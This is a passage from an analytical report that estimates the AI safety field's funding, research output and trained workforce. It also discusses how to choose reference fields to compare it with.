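| Company safety teams, 2026 | $190 million to $370 million | 373 staff at an assumed cost each, without computing power |
| Government | at least tens of millions of dollars | One round of UK grants and a partial staff count |

Adding these rows would mix two different years, and grants with estimated costs. But they show that philanthropy was probably the largest source of money outside the companies in 2025, and that company teams cost the same order of magnitude.

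### Field building alone

Coefficient's capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. If the $351 million includes all of its grants, about 43% of that money went to field building. The team had 11 staff, a third of Coefficient's AI grantmakers by Asya's count, so its share of the staff was roughly similar to its share of the grants.

The $150 million includes some money that went to more than AI safety field building. One of the team's biggest grantees, the Centre for Effective Altruism, runs conferences for effective altruism, a movement that urges people to give where their money does the most good. Those conferences also attract people who work on global health or animal welfare. The figure leaves out any field building that other teams pay for. In 2026, for instance, Coefficient approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that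 encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

The other funders in the bulletin together gave about $150 million in 2025, but the bulletin does not break down their grants by purpose. If they also spent 43% on field building, that would add about $65 million and bring the total to $215 million. They probably spent a smaller share, since some of them, such as Schmidt Sciences, mainly fund academic research. A reasonable range for philanthropic field building in 2025 is therefore $150 million to $215 million.

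Organisations that do both research and field building make the range hard to narrow. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced commitments that will pay for both at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that also runs events. Its backers include Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is funded by Jaan Tallinn. The funders' own totals already include this money, so adding FAR.AI's $30 million would count it twice. Counting all of it as research would leave out the spending on events.

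The 2025 proportion of 43% probably does not hold for 2026. At that rate, $1 billion would include $430 million for field building at Coefficient alone. But the largest grants Coefficient has described for 2026, to Resolution, Redwood and Epoch, are for research and data, so field building's share has probably fallen even as the amount has risen.

### The critics' totals

Critics of AI safety funding usually quote a running total. In Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of AI "doomers", put effective altruist funding for work on existential risk from AI at half a billion dollars since 2014. Weiss-Blatt's total was more than $1 billion by November 2025 and reached $2.879 billion in October 2026. Roytburg (2025) reported in *Fortune* that David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial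 Complex".

A running total can only go up, so its growth is weak evidence that a field is getting bigger. This one also adds together four kinds of money: past grants, transfers of capital, recommendations and projected commitments for 2026. Only past grants clearly belong in a total of what donors have given, because projected commitments are grants not yet made and the other two kinds can be counted twice. When a donor moves capital into a fund, the same money can appear again as the fund's grants. When an adviser such as Longview recommends a grant, the client who pays may report it as well.

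A new fund called Lightcone Commons shows how the overlap arises. The bulletin forecasts that it will give away $20 million in 2026. Its first money comes from Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and others, and all three named donors also give through other channels that a count would include. Weiss-Blatt's sum might roughly measure how much money AI safety donors have moved or promised since 2014, but it does not measure what the field has spent, and dividing it by the number of years would not give an annual budget.

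Annual figures can also mislead if they cover every cause. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* reports that six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism deployed $1.25 billion in 2025. Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that Coefficient directed over $1 billion that year to all of its causes. If Coefficient is one of the six, most of the $1.25 billion is its spending on everything from global health to farm animals.

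The biggest number comes from *The $43 Billion Machine*, by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group. It describes a network of effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic that has "deployed" $5.9 billion and publicly committed another $37.8 billion.

The $37.8 billion is an estimate of what the seven Anthropic co-founders' pledges were worth in early 2026. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* shows the calculation. *Forbes* estimated that each co-founder held about 1.8% of the company, which investors had just valued at $380 billion. Each had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth:

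1.8% × $380 billion × 80% ≈ $5.4 billion each, and 7 × $5.4 billion = $37.8 billion

Without rounding at the first step, the answer is $38.3 billion. The Bull Moose Project's figure matches Transformer's to the decimal, including the effect of that rounding, so it very likely comes from the same calculation.

This sum changes with the price of Anthropic's shares. At the company's stock market debut, the same pledges were worth $112 billion, three times as much. The money is also not reserved for AI safety, and Transformer could offer only educated guesses about where it would go.

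The $5.9 billion covers all causes. The largest identified part is $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient, which also funds global health and farm animal welfare. Even in 2025, after Coefficient's AI grants had doubled, about a third of its giving went to AI safety. Coefficient had given about $7 billion to all causes by September 2026, well above $3.9 billion, so the Bull Moose Project may have used an older or incomplete list of grants.

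The group also reports $611 million in political donations, 99.8% of it to Democrats, but doesn't make clear whether the $5.9 billion includes them. In the press release *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, Buzzetti rounded the total to $6 billion and described all of it as spending in support of Democrats and left-wing causes. Money for vaccines and global health charities does not fit that description, and the political donations equal about a tenth of the total.

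The group has its own stake in the argument. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* reports that the group shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which is overseen by a former chief of staff to President Trump. The same post reports that Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors and executives, raised $125 million in a year. That is slightly less than Coefficient's capacity-building team gave away in 2025.

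### From $43.7 billion to one year of field building

The Bull Moose Project's two figures add up to $43.7 billion. The table below reduces that sum step by step to the amount that philanthropists gave to AI safety field building in 2025.

| Step | What is left | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Start with the headline | Money deployed and money pledged | $43.7 billion |
| Drop the pledges | All donors, all causes, all years | $5.9 billion |
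| Keep the funder with usable annual figures | Coefficient's grants, all causes, all years | $3.9 billion |
| Take one year | Coefficient, all causes, 2025 | just over $1 billion |
| Take one cause | Coefficient, AI safety, 2025 | $351 million |
| Take one kind of work | Coefficient, field building, 2025 | about $150 million |
| Add the other funders back | All funders, field building, 2025 | $150 million to $215 million |

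Dropping the pledges removes 86% of the headline figure. Keeping only Coefficient removes another $2 billion, some of it from donors such as Reid Hoffman, Reed Hastings and Sam Bankman-Fried. The last row adds back the other funders' AI safety money for 2025.

From the fourth row on, the figures are Coefficient's own, because dividing a running total by the number of years doesn't give a reliable figure for any one year. Spreading $3.9 billion evenly over the twelve years from 2014 to 2025 gives $325 million a year for all causes, less than a third of what Coefficient gave in 2025. Giving grew fast over that period, so the average is too high for the early years and much too low for the latest one.

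The result is less than half of 1% of the headline figure. It counts grants, and trainers and event organisers probably spent less than the grant total in 2025, since some of those grants run into 2026 and beyond.

Advocates who call the field tiny underestimate it if they rely on old totals. Coefficient's AI commitments doubled between 2024 and 2025 and were set to nearly triple in 2026, so a total that was accurate two years ago is now far too low.

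### Dependence on a few donors

As critics say, the money comes from very few people. Coefficient gave about 70% of the $500 million that philanthropists put into AI safety in 2025. Donors other than Moskovitz and Cari Tuna supplied just over $200 million of Coefficient's giving across all causes that year. Coefficient has raised much of its outside money for global health, so the couple probably funds more than 80% of its AI grants.

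Other fields depend on large donors too. The Gates Foundation gave 83% of the philanthropic money for neglected-disease research in 2023, according to Impact Global Health. In 2017 a researcher on the G-FINDER survey told Devex that two donors had supplied two thirds of all the field's funding for ten years (*R&D for neglected diseases reliant on just two donors, G-FINDER report warns*).

Governments paid for 63% of neglected-disease research in 2023, the lowest share on record. AI safety has much less public money to fall back on if its main donors stop funding it.

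Donors also influence which ideas survive. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group campaigning to halt advanced AI development, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Berger told Semafor that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". But Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient under its earlier name, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

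Much of the next wave of donations will come from shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, which may tie the field more closely to the companies it examines. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that a fall in those shares would cut the budget for scrutinising AI companies when scrutiny mattered most.

The same dependence affects the evidence on the field's size. Coefficient funds 80,000 Hours, BlueDot Impact and Transformer, and the bulletin's Coefficient figure comes from Coefficient's own grant lists. That does not make their numbers wrong, and some come with more explanation than the critics give. But nearly all the published data comes from sources with a stake in the answer. G-FINDER has the same weakness, though it requests accounts from hundreds of organisations.

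### China, where philanthropy is the wrong measure

Adding up donations works fairly well for the United States and Britain, where donors pay for much of the field. For China it gives a figure close to zero. Independent AI safety work there has "basically no money", according to ChinaTalk.

The reason is partly legal. China's Charity Law of 2016 requires charities to register, disclose their finances and work under the leadership of the Communist Party. A second law from the same year requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the public-security authorities. An American funder therefore cannot simply send grants to a Chinese safety group. Shawn Shieh, a researcher at the British charity ODI, found that many Chinese nonprofits went from getting 80–90% of their money abroad to getting 80–90% of it at home in the years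 after the law.

Chinese philanthropy is also smaller and more cautious than American philanthropy. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies gave 77% of the Chinese total, and most of the money went to established causes such as health and education. China has 539 billionaires, but none has become a major funder of AI safety like Dustin Moskovitz.

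The Chinese state funds most of the country's AI safety work, through institutions that also do other work. Shanghai AI Lab has a dedicated safety programme but also builds language models. It produces about one in ten of the papers in a database of Chinese frontier-safety research kept by the consultancy Concordia AI. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a large think tank under the industry ministry, covers safety among other subjects. In February 2025 China launched CnAISDA, its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It is a network of people who already work at Tsinghua University, the academy and other bodies, and it has no budget or staff of its own.

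Leaving these institutions out makes China's safety research look almost nonexistent, but counting their whole budgets would make it look enormous, because most of the money pays for other work, including more capable models. The sensible method is the OECD's, which divides staff time between activities, but it needs time records from inside the institutions. Adding CnAISDA as a separate item would count the same people twice.

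A philanthropic total is less misleading for field building than for research. In the West, a graduate can join a small nonprofit and spend years on a question that no government or company cares about yet. ChinaTalk reports that graduates in China mostly choose between an underfunded PhD and a handful of posts, and that many who care about safety treat it as a hobby. Universities also build the field by training some safety researchers, but a philanthropic total leaves out what they spend on doctoral students. Papers are a better starting point than money for measuring the research itself, because Chinese labs publish safety papers under their own names even when their budgets don't separate safety from other work.

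## Counting results: papers and trained people

Staff and money measure a field's inputs, and its outputs are mostly research and trained people. Papers are public and dated, and most name their authors' employers. But AI safety has no journal of its own, no single category in the main research repositories, and no accepted rule for what belongs. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project connected with Georgetown's CSET, explains that it therefore had to write its own definition before it could count anything.

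### Marking out a field in the literature

The simplest way to count papers is to search for a list of words. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched titles and abstracts from the biggest machine-learning and language-technology conferences for terms such as "safe", "harm", "risk" and "jailbreak" (a trick for getting a model to ignore its safeguards), and for words tied to particular dangers, such as "toxic" and "cyber". Such a search takes little effort and anyone can repeat it, but words can have other meanings. For example, the published list includes "representation" under fairness, but in machine learning the word also commonly refers to how a model encodes its input. They replaced some general words with narrower phrases, such as "child" with "child abuse". They did not check the matches by hand because there were too many papers and they were more interested in trends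 than in precise numbers.

Grouping papers by their citations can catch a safety paper that uses none of the expected words. ETO's *Documentation* for its research clusters describes nearly 92,000 groups of articles that cite each other unusually often and have similar titles and abstracts. Someone still has to decide which clusters are about safety, though, and a young field cites older, related fields heavily, so its papers can end up scattered among clusters on other subjects.

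A third option is to have a language model compare each title and abstract with a written definition. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) did this for 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025, because a word's meaning depends on context. "Alignment", for example, can refer to human values or to lining up two images. A cheap model first sorted every paper into safety, ethics, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning, and kept doubtful cases, which left 3,172 safety papers. A second pass with a much longer prompt judged how central safety was to each one, and Silva dropped the papers where it was a side note, leaving 2,182.

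Many studies combine these methods. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* started from 102,329 conference papers and used keywords to pick the ones that a model would judge. This saves money, but the model cannot recover papers that the keywords missed.

To train its own classifier, ETO started with articles that CSET staff had labelled by hand. It wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, to predict those labels, and used the best rules to label a much larger set of articles. It trained the classifier on that set and ran it on every English-language AI article in the Merged Academic Corpus, a collection of over 280 million scholarly articles described in ETO's *Documentation*.

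### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well any of these methods works. Precision is the share of the papers found that belong to the field. Recall is the share of the field's papers that the method found.

Suppose 1,000 papers in a set of 20,000 are about safety, and a search finds 800 of them along with 200 about other topics. Precision and recall are both 80%. The search returns 1,000 papers, which is the right total, although a fifth of them are not about safety.

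Now suppose that the search is a little looser and lets in 5% of the 19,000 other papers. That adds 950 wrong papers to the 800 right ones, and the search reports 1,750. An error rate of 5% sounds small, but because safety papers are rare, it makes the field look 75% bigger than it is. Anyone who knows both numbers can correct the total:

true number = number found × precision ÷ recall

In the looser search, precision is 46%, recall is still 80%, and the formula returns 1,000. Precision is fairly easy to estimate by reading a sample of the papers found. Estimating recall requires reading a sample of the rejected papers, and that sample must be large when few of them are about safety.

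Published checks of how papers were classified are partial. ETO kept only labelling rules with a precision of at least 74%, but that figure applies to the individual rules, not the classifier trained on them. Silva ran a second model from another developer on samples of the papers. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper at the first stage for 98% of the sampled papers, and on whether the concern was central enough at the second stage for 85%.

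The 85% is less impressive than it looks, because most papers pass the second stage and two careless judges would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Silva reports a kappa of 0.46 for this stage, compared with 0.89 for the first, and calls this stage's label the weakest in the study. The 0.46 implies that the models would have agreed on about 72% of the papers by chance.

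One of the study's authors then settled 131 disagreements between the models by reading the titles and abstracts, and sided with the study's own labels in 96 of them. The study did worst at the first stage, where the author overruled it in 18 of 30 cases, all of them papers it had kept but should have dropped. The first stage is designed to keep doubtful papers, so it will make that kind of mistake, and the second stage exists to catch it. The author never saw papers on which both models made the same mistake, so these figures are not estimates of precision or recall.

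### Why the published shares differ

Recent estimates of safety's share of AI papers run from about 3% to 17%. One of the higher estimates, from *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), needs a correction before it can be compared with the others. Strauss, Moure and colleagues counted papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. They credited each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, adds half a paper to OpenAI's total.

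On that basis, one table in Strauss and colleagues' paper gives 438 safety and reliability papers out of 3,140 for the universities and 255 out of 1,272 for the companies, or 14% and 20%. But the larger numbers, labeled "All Generative AI", seem to leave out the safety papers. Adding them gives 3,578 and 1,527, which are exactly the totals reported elsewhere in the paper. The correct shares are therefore 12% and 17%.

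ETO's latest figures imply that about 3% of AI articles are about safety. Its *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the total, so the total is about 56,000. Its page for AI as a whole lists 459,932 articles with Chinese authors, or 25% of the total, so that total is about 1.84 million. Both totals are approximate because ETO rounds its percentages.

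| Count | What counts as safety | Papers divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva, 2025 | Narrow: risks from highly capable systems | All main-track papers at ten conferences | 6.4% |
| Silva, 2020–2025 | The same | The same, over six years | 3.1% |
| *Mind the Gap!*, 2020–2025 | Broader: adds robustness and explainability | All papers at twelve conferences | 2.8% |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2025 | Very broad: adds hate speech, discrimination and false information | All papers at the top conferences | about 12% |
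| Strauss and colleagues, universities, 2020 to March 2025 | Very broad: adds bias, privacy and performance testing | Generative-AI papers from six universities | 12% |
| Strauss and colleagues, companies, 2020 to March 2025 | The same | Generative-AI papers from five companies | 17% |
| ETO, 2019–2024 | Broad: adds robustness, explainability and bias | All English-language AI articles | about 3% |

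Silva's data show the effect of the definition most clearly, because the definition can change while the set of papers stays the same. In 2025 the ten conferences accepted 20,160 papers, of which 1,282 were about safety in Silva's narrow sense. Another 1,213 were about ethics, which covers discrimination, privacy and similar harms. Counting both nearly doubles the share, from 6.4% to 12.4%, which is close to Chalkidis and Søgaard's 12%. The match is partly luck, because Chalkidis and Søgaard's keywords include factual errors, which Silva files under reliability, and Silva's ethics papers include many on privacy, which is not one of Chalkidis and Søgaard's topics.

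The choice of definition also changes the growth rate. Safety in the narrow sense rose from 0.5% of papers (34) in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, about a 13-fold increase. Safety and ethics together rose from 5.1% to 12.4%, less than a 2.5-fold increase, because ethics was already established in 2020 and then grew only as fast as the conferences did. Chalkidis and Søgaard's broad measure likewise rose only from 9% in 2022 to 12% in 2025. Advocates will prefer the narrow definition if they want to show fast growth and the broad one if they want to show a large field.

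Silva also compared classifications of individual papers with those in *Mind the Gap!*, whose definition of safety includes robustness and explainability. Silva's first-stage screen covered 1,882 papers that *Mind the Gap!* had classed as safety. It classed only 27% of them as safety, 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and the rest as ethics. Some of the general machine learning papers used safety-related words in another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning.

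The overlap is poor in the other direction too. Silva's comparison implies that only about 680 of the 3,172 papers in its first-stage safety class match any paper in *Mind the Gap!*, partly because *Mind the Gap!* lacks the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest conferences. The two studies still arrive at nearly the same share for 2020 to 2025, 3.1% and 2.8%, but from mostly different papers, so the agreement is weak evidence that they measured the same field.

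Co-authorship gives some evidence on whether ethics should count as part of the same field. *Mind the Gap!* found that 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same category, which suggests two communities with little contact. The split is less clear in its classification of authors, where 51% of the 4,564 with at least two papers had a mixed record.

The share depends as much on which papers are counted in the total as on the definition. Silva's share is 6.4% for 2025 but 3.1% over the full six years, because the early years had few safety papers. Restricting the total to generative AI raises the share. Chalkidis and Søgaard estimate that about half of the 2025 papers concerned generative AI. If all of Silva's 1,282 safety papers were among them, safety would make up about 13% of generative-AI papers. This is an upper limit, because some safety papers study other kinds of model,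 but it shows why the figures from Strauss and colleagues are so high.

ETO's denominator, by contrast, includes every use of AI that researchers write about in English. Medicine alone accounts for roughly 10% of the total, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. ETO uses a much broader definition than Silva and counts about 25 times as many safety papers, yet both put safety's share at 3% over six years.

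A change in ETO's figure between editions is not reliable evidence of growth. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* put safety at about 2% of AI research for 2018 to 2023, and a later edition put it at 3% for 2019 to 2024. Between those editions, the American share of safety articles fell from 30% to 21%, far too large a drop to result from moving the window by one year. ETO had also improved its records of authors' employers and changed how it classifies research fields, so some of the increase in safety's share may come from the new records.

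Comparisons within one edition are safer because they use the same definition and records. Safety articles make up 4.5% of the AI articles with American authors and 1.5% of those with Chinese authors. China publishes far more AI research than the United States but a little over half as many safety articles. The figures leave out work published only in Chinese, so they may understate China's share.

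Silva's 6.4% is the best recent figure for AI safety in the narrow sense, because it covers a single recent year and has a published definition and some human checking. It fits with the core count of staff, while the 12% figures fit better with the wide count, which includes company staff who work on any kind of harm.

### What a count of papers leaves out

Silva counted only main-track conference papers, which excludes workshops, journals, preprints and industry reports. These exclusions matter more for AI safety than for most fields. Anthropic, one of the field's main employers, publishes on its own website, so Strauss and colleagues found none of its papers in OpenAlex, a large open database of research. They had to collect its work, and some of OpenAI's, from the companies' sites.

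In Silva's data, 72% of safety papers are about interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers are about scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or the control of untrusted models. More of that work may appear in reports and preprints, but a donor who cares mainly about those dangers would be wrong to treat 6.4% as their share of AI research.

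A paper count also gives every paper equal weight. Strauss and colleagues credit OpenAI with 64 generative-AI papers, adjusted for authorship, and the universities with 3,578. OpenAI's papers average 278 citations, while the universities' average 22. Weighting by citations corrects for some of this but makes the total depend on a few highly cited papers. Strauss and colleagues note that their data seem to omit one OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations. Including it would raise the company's total of 17,709 citations by almost three quarters.

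Growth in the number of papers does not show that field building worked. Researchers may take up safety because their employer needs it, because it has become easier to publish, or because a course persuaded them. To connect its spending with results, a funder has to track the people it trained.

### From participants to conversions

Training programmes can report participants, graduates or conversions, but only conversions are much use for judging whether the field has grown. BlueDot Impact's conversion rate of about one in seven measures results, while the figure of about 2,000 research fellows expected in 2026 counts only places.

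A conversion rate depends on whom the programme counts, when it counts them, and what it accepts as a job in the field. Suppose a fellowship trains 100 people and surveys them a year later. Of the 80 who reply, 60 say they work on AI safety full time, so the fellowship can report a rate of 75% of respondents. The true rate for all 100 is 60% if none of the other 20 work in the field, and 80% if all of them do. People who have left the field have less reason to answer, so the true rate is probably closer to 60%.

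When the survey is done also matters, because a fellow may take a short contract in the field and then leave. *Where do AI safety fellows go*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyses more than 600 former fellows, lists further questions its data could help answer, including what share of alumni still work in AI safety one, two or three years after a fellowship, and which fellowships lead to which employers.

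The analysis also covers how people with different academic backgrounds move through several fellowships. Adding up programmes' own results can count these people more than once. Someone who takes an introductory course, attends a training camp, completes a fellowship and then joins a safety team may count as a conversion for all three programmes, so a funder that adds the three reports together would count three new researchers instead of one. A list of named alumni across programmes would solve this, much as G-FINDER's identifiers do for grants.

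### The cost of one additional researcher

The invented fellowship spent $5 million and 60 of its fellows work in the field, so it cost about $83,000 per conversion. That would be the cost of adding a researcher to the field only if none of the 60 would have joined without the fellowship. Selective programmes look for people who already have the skills and interest, and who are therefore the most likely to enter the field without help. Better selection therefore raises the conversion rate even if the training has no effect.

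What a funder needs is the number of additional researchers, meaning those who would not otherwise have joined. If the programme multiplies a person's chance of joining by *m*, then:

additional researchers = conversions × (1 − 1/*m*)

80,000 Hours assumed that BlueDot's courses raise each person's chance by 10%, which corresponds to an *m* of 1.1. A more optimistic assumption is that the fellowship doubles each person's chance (*m* = 2).

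| Assumption | Would have joined anyway | Additional researchers | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fellowship makes joining 10% more likely | about 55 | about 5.5 | about $917,000 |
| The fellowship doubles the chance of joining | 30 | 30 | about $167,000 |

The fellowship, its budget and its conversion rate are the same in both rows, but the cost per additional researcher differs by a factor of 5.5. In both rows, that cost is at least twice the cost per conversion. Two programmes with the same cost per conversion can therefore differ greatly in value for money.

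The estimate also depends on how the assumption is worded. If "10% more likely" means that a 13% chance of joining the field rises to about 14%, BlueDot's courses would account for about 100 of its 7,000 participants' careers. If it means an increase of ten percentage points, they would account for about 700.

The calculation is also too harsh in one respect, because it ignores that a programme can bring people into the field sooner. Suppose careers last ten years and, under the pessimistic assumption, the 55 people who would have joined anyway would have done so a year later. The 5.5 additional researchers contribute 55 years of work, and the earlier starts contribute another 55. Including the earlier starts halves the cost of each additional year of work, from about $92,000 to about $46,000.

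Counting the trained fellows who get jobs may also overstate how much a program adds to the field. If employers have money for a fixed number of posts, a fellow who gets one keeps someone else out, and the field gains only the difference in quality between them. If employers have posts they cannot fill, each additional candidate who meets their standard adds to the field. 80,000 Hours describes employers who receive hundreds of applications but compete for the same few candidates, which suggests that both happen, depending on the job.

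Programmes could measure *m* instead of assuming it. Asking alumni whether they would have joined anyway is easy, but people are poor judges of what they would have done, and grateful alumni may overstate the programme's effect. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place is better, since the two groups should be similar. Choosing by lottery among applicants near the cut-off would be better still, because only chance would separate the two groups. Either comparison requires the programme to track the people it rejected, some of whom will have joined another programme, which makes the effect look smaller. *Where do AI safety fellows go* lists the fellowships' counterfactual effect as the hardest of its open questions, and its author writes that a way to answer it "escapes me at the moment".

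Dividing grants by the number of people added gives a rough cost per added person for the field as a whole. Philanthropists gave between $150 million and $215 million for field building in 2025. If the core field had grown by 25% in the previous year to reach roughly 960 FTEs, it would have gained about 190 people, at $780,000 to $1.1 million each. If it had grown by 40%, it would have gained about 270, at $550,000 to $780,000 each.

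These sums are closer to the pessimistic row of the table, but they include costs that a single fellowship does not have. The grants also paid for conferences and for student groups whose members may not look for work for years, and some of the money was for other fields or other years. The gain of 190 leaves out people who joined company teams or university groups outside the count, and those who replaced others who had left. All of this makes the cost per person look too high, but some of the 190 would have joined without any field building, which has the opposite effect.

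## Choosing which fields to compare with

Whether a core of about 1,000 people is large or small depends on the field it is compared with, and the choice of that field can matter more than any error in the count.

### The reference class problem

A 50-year-old Danish woman who smokes and runs marathons belongs to the classes of Danish women, smokers and marathon runners. Each class has its own death rate, so an insurer could quote three different chances that she will reach 80. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, divides it into two puzzles. The first is what her chance really is, and he answers that a chance is always relative to some description of her. The second is which description she should rely on when making a decision, and he concedes that this remains unsolved.

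AI safety is a research subject, a response to a possible disaster, a cause that a few rich donors support, and a check on an industry. Each description suggests different fields to compare it with, and AI safety can be large compared with some of them and tiny compared with others.

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes how to use reference classes to forecast the cost of a road or railway. The forecaster collects similar past projects, calculates how far each went over budget, and places the new project within that range of results instead of relying on the planners' own estimate. The class must be broad enough to support statistics and narrow enough that its members are comparable.

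The forecast depends heavily on the class. In figures Flyvbjerg helped produce for the UK's Department for Transport, a planner who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget must add 32% to the estimate for a road and 57% for a railway. Guided buses on wheels belong with roads, and guided buses on tracks belong with railways. A guided bus scheme estimated at £100 million would therefore need a budget of £132 million if it ran on wheels and £157 million if it ran on tracks.

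Flyvbjerg could defend these classes with data. Statistical tests suggested that the projects in each class carried similar risks, the road class alone had 172 completed projects, and a project's final cost eventually shows how good its forecast was. No later outcome will show how many people AI safety should have had in 2025, so a writer who prefers one class to another has to argue from what its members have in common with AI safety and from the question at hand.

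### Green jobs, Apollo and Newton

Readers of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* disagreed in the comments about which fields to compare with AI safety. One compared McAleese's figure of 1,100 FTEs with 690,900 green jobs in the UK and 16.2 million renewable-energy jobs worldwide, to hint at "how puny" the AI safety numbers were. Another liked the idea of a comparison but objected that green jobs are not research jobs.

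The official definition supports the objection. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, counts all employment in activities that help protect or restore the environment. The largest such activity in the 2023 figures was waste, with 158,400 FTEs, or 144 times McAleese's entire count. An equally broad count of AI safety would include content moderators, compliance officers and the people who patch software that AI systems could attack.

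The ONS has also since revised its green-jobs figure. In March 2026 it estimated 652,100 green jobs for 2024, 10,800 fewer than in 2023. The revised figure for 2023 is therefore about 662,900. This is 28,000 below the figure the commenter used, a difference 25 times McAleese's figure for the AI safety field.

McAleese replied that a reference class was hard to pick because staff numbers vary so widely, from one person, Isaac Newton, for the law of gravitation to about 400,000 for the Apollo programme. Four projects between these extremes seemed more comparable to McAleese: the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, the Human Genome Project, the ITER fusion reactor and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. McAleese concluded that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. A reader answered that this might be enough, but that having too few people seemed much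 worse than having too many.

The numbers for the middle group came from ChatGPT with web search, so they need checking. The vaccine and genome figures have no other source in the exchange and are best left out. The rest can be checked against what the organisations publish.

The Apollo figure is about right for the peak. According to NASA's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, the agency's workforce grew to 433,000 people, with 390,000 in industry, 33,000 at NASA's own centres and 10,000 in universities. *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* puts contractor employees at 36,500 in 1960 and 376,700 in 1965. But the peak was short, and by the first landing in 1969 the workforce had fallen by 190,000.

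For CERN, the chatbot gave about 3,000 researchers on site and 15,000 collaborators around the world. The total is close to the more than 17,500 people that CERN's *Our people* reports as of 2017, but the split is wrong. CERN has about 2,500 staff, and its *Who we are* says they range from physicists to chefs. Most of the others are visiting scientists, some of whom come only for a seminar.

The chatbot's figures for ITER, an experimental reactor under construction in southern France, look too high at 2,000 engineers and scientists and 5,000 FTEs in all. ITER (2026) reports 1,092 staff at the end of 2025. Its 2021 financial report listed 1,000 staff, 300 associates, visiting researchers, experts and interns, and 2,300 people on the construction site, or 3,600 in total. The rest of the gap may depend on whether the count includes the people who make ITER's components. ITER's members contribute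 about 90% of the components in kind, according to Loarte (2026), in *WAAS Talks on Science for Human Security*, so the people who make them work for factories and laboratories elsewhere.

Even a count of one for Newton depends on who is included. Newton relied on Johannes Kepler's laws of planetary motion, and Kepler relied on decades of observations by Tycho Brahe and his assistants.

### Four kinds of comparison field

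Climate change and cancer are whole-problem fields, meaning that a count of them includes everyone who works on the problem, from laboratory researchers to people who install heat pumps or give chemotherapy. Such a count shows how much effort a society makes once it has accepted that a problem is serious and broadly knows what to do about it, but it is a poor guide to how many researchers a young field needs.

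The result also depends on what the writer counts. Philanthropists gave between 18 and 30 times as much to climate change mitigation in 2023 as they committed to AI safety in 2025. Renewable energy, which is only part of the response to climate change, employs nearly 15,000 times as many people as McAleese counted in AI safety. Most of those people sell or install something that customers pay for, so the jobs ratio mainly measures the size of a market.

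Safety work inside a technology, as in aviation, nuclear power or computer security, is closer to AI safety in purpose. One group builds something and another looks for ways it can fail, sometimes within the same company. These fields can show how an industry divides its effort and who pays for the checking. But the size of the safety effort partly reflects the law, because an airliner cannot carry paying passengers until a regulator has certified its design. Ordinary engineers also do much of the work, and they are as hard to count in an aircraft factory as at Anthropic.

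Bioethics is an example of a young field that funders built on purpose. Only fields like this are directly relevant to field building, because they show how many people a field had after five or ten years of deliberate funding and which methods its funders chose. But the evidence about them is limited, since no statistics office counted bioethicists in 1974, for example.

Single large projects, such as Apollo and ITER, show how many people a defined technical job takes once there is an agreed plan and budget. AI safety has no single employer or agreed plan. Such projects are also weak evidence about field building because they mostly hire engineers trained elsewhere. CERN fits this category only loosely because it is a permanent laboratory that has run many projects.

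### Matching a field to AI safety

Five criteria help to decide which fields are worth comparing:

- **Age.** How long has the field existed?
- **Aim.** Does it try to prevent harm from something that other people are making or doing?
- **Who pays.** Does the money come from a few donors, companies, governments or customers?
- **Research or advocacy.** Does it do technical research, try to change policy, or both?
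- **Commercial counterpart.** Does it face a much larger industry that profits from the activity it is trying to make safe?

AI safety's age is the hardest of these criteria to state. The oldest organisation in McAleese's technical table, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, dates from 2000, but 52 of the 66 active organisations opened in 2021 or later, and the median in 2022. The field aims to prevent harm from a technology and is funded by a few donors, the AI companies and some public money. A little over half of the core does technical work, and the rest does policy, advocacy and similar work. Its commercial counterpart is the AI industry.

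The table below scores each candidate field 1 for a good match with AI safety, ½ for a partial match and 0 for a poor one.

| Field | Age | Aim | Who pays | Research or advocacy | Commercial counterpart | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
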